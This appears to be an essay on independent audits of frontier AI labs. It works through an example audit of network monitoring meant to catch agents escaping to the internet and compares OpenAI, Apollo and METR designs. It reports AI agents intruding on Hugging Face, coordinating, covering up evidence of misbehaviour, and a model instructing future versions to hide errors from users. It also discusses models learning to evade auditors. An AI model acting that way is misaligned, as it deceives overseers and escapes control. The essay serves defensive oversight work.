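- An outsider discovers the agent's activity before the developer does.

OpenAI's July evaluations would have failed this test, since Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first.

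Most of these observations depend on trustworthy records. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Our auditor would want a second set of network records, kept on equipment that agents can't reach, to compare with the first.

### Finding where the claim depends on people

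The claim depends on people as well as technology. An engineer who adds new machines has to connect them to the monitor. A responder has to read the alert correctly and know whom to call, and that person has to be awake and willing to stop expensive work. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's governance, points out that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's employees decided whether and how to supervise the model, what to do when they found agents coordinating, and how soon to resume after a partial repair.

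Staff often know where a safeguard is weak. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. In the example, an engineer mentions privately that an older cluster of computers sends its network records somewhere else. The auditor keeps the remark private and checks it by adding the older cluster to the test plan, along with several others so that the choice doesn't identify the engineer.

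A test can also turn an employee's private remark into evidence that the auditor may publish, even under terms as strict as Apollo's at OpenAI. But staff have to be able to reach the auditor without the company's knowledge, which those terms make difficult. The auditor should also log every staff report and note whether they tested, postponed or rejected it, and why. Otherwise the awkward reports will tend to be the ones left untested.

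### Choosing the checks and the pass mark

The claim needs several kinds of check because it can fail in different ways.

| Check | Do staff know beforehand? | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Yes | Goes through the network and the alert procedure with the engineers who run them |
| Records check | No | Picks ten random past days and compares the list of evaluations with the list of monitored runs |
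| Scripted crossings | They know the quarter, not the times or machines | Runs a harmless program that sends a marked message to a server the auditor owns |
| Drills | No | Stages a crossing at a random hour and times the response up to the decision to stop |
| Adversarial test | A few people do | Gives two skilled testers ten working days to get a message out of a copy of the test environment without an alert |

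The auditor should check records before reviewing the design. If the design review comes first, staff will know which claim is being tested and can tidy up before anyone asks for records.

A script is safer than a capable model, as AISI's accident with open internet access showed. But a script tests only the routes its author thought of, so the audit programme also needs human testers.

The auditor writes down the pass mark before any test begins, because once tests have failed, somebody will usually have a plausible reason why those failures shouldn't count. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to set the criteria themselves, rather than having to accept the company's.

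The auditor requires the monitor to catch all 60 scripted crossings because, as calculated earlier, 59 clean results are enough to support a detection rate of 95%. Sixty drills would exhaust the staff, so the auditor settles for one a month. If the staff pass all 12 drills in a year, their failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

A crossing counts as noticed only if both the monitor and the staff succeed, so the two limits have to be multiplied:

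0.95 × 0.78 ≈ 0.74

A perfect year would therefore support only the claim that the developer notices about three in four crossings in time. Confidence in that claim is also closer to 90% than 95%, because either limit could be wrong. Claiming 95% for the whole chain would take many more drills, so the developer should probably claim less.

The pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms, say two unnecessary pages a week. Without one, a monitor that raises an alert for every run would pass.

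### Recording and repairing what the auditor finds

Suppose the monitor detects 57 of the 60 crossings, or 95%. All three misses are on the older cluster, where the auditor tried only those three crossings. The monitor works well on most machines but apparently not at all on that cluster. Someone who hadn't written down the rule might still count the 95% as a pass. Suppose also that, in a Saturday night drill, the responder reads the alert correctly but can't find anyone with the authority to stop the run.

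The auditor grades each finding by the harm the gap could have allowed. The test messages did no harm, so grading by actual harm would make every finding look trivial.

| Severity | Meaning | Finding in the example | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent could leave without any alert | The older cluster | Stop evaluations there the same day and repair the fault before restarting |
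| Serious | The alert works, but nobody who can stop the run hears in time | The Saturday drill | Name a stand-in within two days and finish the repair within 14 |
| Moderate | The alert or call is late, but arrives within two hours | None | Repair within 30 days |
| Minor | The safeguard works but its documents are wrong | The network diagram omits the cluster | Correct the diagram at the next revision |

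Each repair needs one named person and a date. It also needs an explanation of the cause, which OpenAI's July repairs lacked. Connecting the older cluster to the monitor would fix the immediate problem, but the cause is that nobody checks monitoring when the company adds machines. A better repair would be software that starts an evaluation only after checking that the monitor is recording.

The auditor then runs a second round of tests, which should use different machines, different kinds of traffic and a different night of the week, preferably with a new tester. Repeating the same three crossings would show only that the developer had fixed the older cluster.

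This second test is easy to leave out. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. According to CNA, OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

If the second round is clean, the auditor's conclusion should name the machines, the monitor's version and the models covered, and give an expiry date, perhaps six months away. The same OpenAI review shows why the version and expiry date matter. The evaluators assessed the monitor as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The public summary appeared on 22 October, when the system had been changing for three months. The conclusion should also name the settings tested because, as Alex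 Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, it is very hard to make sure such results are informative outside them.

### How the published designs compare

In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to have a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, before frontier training continues. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to deploy and also to develop, which includes training it.

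Such an argument gives an auditor specific claims to try to disprove. The case for continuing a training run might rest on three claims: that training hasn't taught the model to evade controls, that the sandbox will contain the model, and that staff will find out if it doesn't. The example tests the third claim. If that claim fails, the developer has to find other support for continuing the run or stop it.

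A safety case also rests on assumptions that its writer may not have stated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers identify and justify them. In the example, the auditor makes three of the assumptions they discuss: that the testers considered all the important routes out, that a scripted program is a fair substitute for a capable model, and that the human testers tried hard enough. They think many such assumptions can't currently be justified well, so a good report would list its assumptions beside the result.

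Apollo Research published its own design on 30 September. It is built around specific claims and public reports, and Apollo has since agreed to test four claims at OpenAI. The claims concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
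- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

A single clear record could refute the third claim, but the claim about training is much harder to test because the evidence may lie in an early version of the model that nobody examined. *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the developer's own teams are too rushed to look carefully, and that even if they did, outsiders would have no reason to trust the result. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will be able to query intermediate versions of the models and see training records, including the models' reasoning and rewards. This is the right kind of access for testing the claim about training, though OpenAI limits it to agreed models and periods.

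METR's October proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is broader and has three parts. For alignment, assessors would analyse a developer's internal incidents and consider whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse problems. For control, they would examine whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught. They would also assess how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wants access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

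| Design | Starting point | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | The developer's own argument that work can continue | OpenAI describes the November outside assessments as complementing its safety cases |
| Apollo's principles | Specific claims that an outsider tries to verify or falsify | Six people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports |
| METR's proposal | Broad questions, including what past incidents reveal | OpenAI agreed to a narrower version covering one training run; Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access |

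All three designs look at models during development. Apollo argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo is probably right, since most of the agents ran on a research prototype.

The designs differ mainly in who decides what to look for. A developer that writes its own safety case can leave out an awkward question. Testing Apollo's four claims gives clearer results but may miss a problem outside them. METR's approach is more likely to find something nobody thought to ask about, but it is harder to say when a company has passed. The approaches work best in sequence, where a broad investigation of incidents comes first and later audits test the claims it produces. OpenAI has so far accepted less of the broad investigation. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, as Mowshowitz notes,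 but its first assignment is limited to one training run.

Apollo's four claims also don't cover what happens after detection, so a company could satisfy all of them and still let a run continue after an alert, as OpenAI did in June. Apollo or OpenAI could fix this by adding a fifth claim, that detecting an attempt stops the run.

Developers have the most experience with the adversarial step. In work reported in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The similar exercise at OpenAI followed that summer. After assessing four developers in February and March, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them very robust. It tentatively planned to repeat that assessment late in the year. No developer appears to have publicly taken a claim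 through every step, from the pass mark to the varied retest.

### What should trigger a new audit?

An audit conclusion may need to be reviewed before it expires if something important changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work by how quickly things change. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture periodically, review major events as they occur, and use automated checks for settings that can change overnight.

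A new model should trigger a review if it is better than its predecessors at the capability the safeguard is meant to contain. For the internet claim, that capability is hacking, so a model that has improved only at writing would not trigger a review. The rule must also cover models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies its risk process to released models, and to internal use in some cases, where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight. An auditor would want to know in advance whether those cases include a research prototype.

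Configuration changes are more frequent and need an automatic check. Each night, a program could compare the machines, monitor version and alert list in use with those listed in the auditor's conclusion. If the company adds a cluster, the conclusion does not cover evaluations run there until the auditor tests it, but the auditor does not have to repeat the other tests.

An incident should reopen every claim it casts doubt on. Near misses should also trigger this, or OpenAI's June alert would not have counted. METR's July proposal for investigating incidents includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR was also investigating Anthropic's break-ins that autumn. A serious failure at one company should prompt others to test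 the same claim, because several had similar incidents that year.

Warning signs during training can also trigger an audit. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and uses this to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. An auditor could ask the company to agree, before a run starts, to a fixed threshold above which it must call for an audit.

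### Giving findings the power to delay work

A critical finding achieves little if the people who want the release can ignore it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that developers' policies already set conditions for halting development when protections are inadequate. The developer usually decides whether those conditions are met. The 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* says that Anthropic sends high-risk cases to its board and a separate trust, Google DeepMind sends them to internal councils, and OpenAI sends them to its leadership and a board committee, with advice from a safety group.

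A finding would be harder to ignore if an evaluation or training run could start or continue only while the claims it depends on have a current conclusion. In the example, the critical finding ends the conclusion for the older cluster, so evaluations there stop without anyone having to argue for it. An executive could overrule this only in writing, with reasons, and the board's safety committee and the auditor would receive a copy that day. The company would publish the number of overrides each year.

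Agreeing on a pass mark beforehand also makes the auditor's job easier. An auditor who personally had to order a halt costing millions would be under great pressure to find the problem less serious. With the pass mark already set, they only have to report that the monitor missed three crossings.

The auditor still needs a way to reach the board if executives don't pass on the finding. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and similar bodies. At OpenAI, those bodies could include its nonprofit. Not For Private Gain says the nonprofit kept control over safety and security decisions when the company restructured, and argues that it must answer for how it handled the July attack.

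None of this binds a board that agrees with its executives. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if regulation relies on evaluations, it should require development to halt when they show unacceptable danger. Short of that, Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of buying AI systems, so that a bad finding would put sales at risk. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027 that includes how evaluation results inform decisions to release models, so there may soon be better evidence of how findings affect a developer's decisions.

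### What are the objections?

Evaluating agents can be expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, note that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on a single hacking benchmark, not counting the engineers' work. But most of the example needs no advanced model. Comparing two lists of runs and sending 60 harmless messages are both cheap, and the largest developers can easily afford the rest. A smaller company could begin with the one or two claims whose failure would do the most harm.

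Delay is a harder objection to dismiss, because outside evaluators need time when developers are most impatient. Their access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Much of the example audit can be done before the new model exists, though, because it tests networks, monitors and staff. A standing agreement would also save negotiating time. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, recalled that he watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Testing early doesn't help with claims about training itself, because the evidence appears only as the run proceeds. Someone then has to decide whether to wait for the auditor or continue without an answer.

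There are also too few auditors, and nobody has a good short-term solution. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for all the assessments that companies and governments request. When Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the reading, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

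Ordinary security auditors could do much of the work in the example, such as checking network records and running drills, which would leave the specialists free to examine questions about deception and training. AI agents can read more records than people can, but Chen and colleagues point out that these tools make mistakes and need evaluation themselves. Judging whether a model is hiding something still requires people who understand such models.

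Developers might also cooperate less with an auditor who arrives unannounced, attacks their systems and reports the results. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A candid audit report could be useful evidence in the next such case. Agreed rules should help, including a chance to correct factual errors and a promise not to name individual employees. The record so far is also mildly encouraging. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access several months after METR had found weaknesses in its monitoring, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a broader test of its own monitors, though both companies were under public pressure by then. An auditor still cannot make a developer take part in a voluntary programme.

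The last objection is that developers will tune their safeguards to pass the audit. For the internet claim, the audit is partly meant to encourage this, because a developer that reworks its monitor until it detects every crossing the auditor can think of has probably built a better monitor. The danger is that the monitor will detect only the particular messages the auditor sends. Retesting with different messages, and keeping their details secret, should reveal that.

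Tuning is much more worrying when the safeguard is the model's own behaviour. If a developer trains a model on the cases an auditor found, the model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid only the misconduct the auditor can detect. Either would improve the next result. The second possibility isn't far-fetched, since UA.News reports that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for its future versions to hide errors from users. Keeping some tests out of training helps, but a model that has learned to hide misconduct in general might pass those too.

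An August 2026 article from Redwood Research describes two ways to show that an alignment test would catch a misaligned model. Researchers can check whether the model is capable of fooling the test, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test detects it. The article argues that current capability tests and auditing games don't provide strong support of either kind. An auditor can therefore say fairly confidently whether agents can reach the internet unnoticed, but can't yet say with the same confidence whether they would want to.
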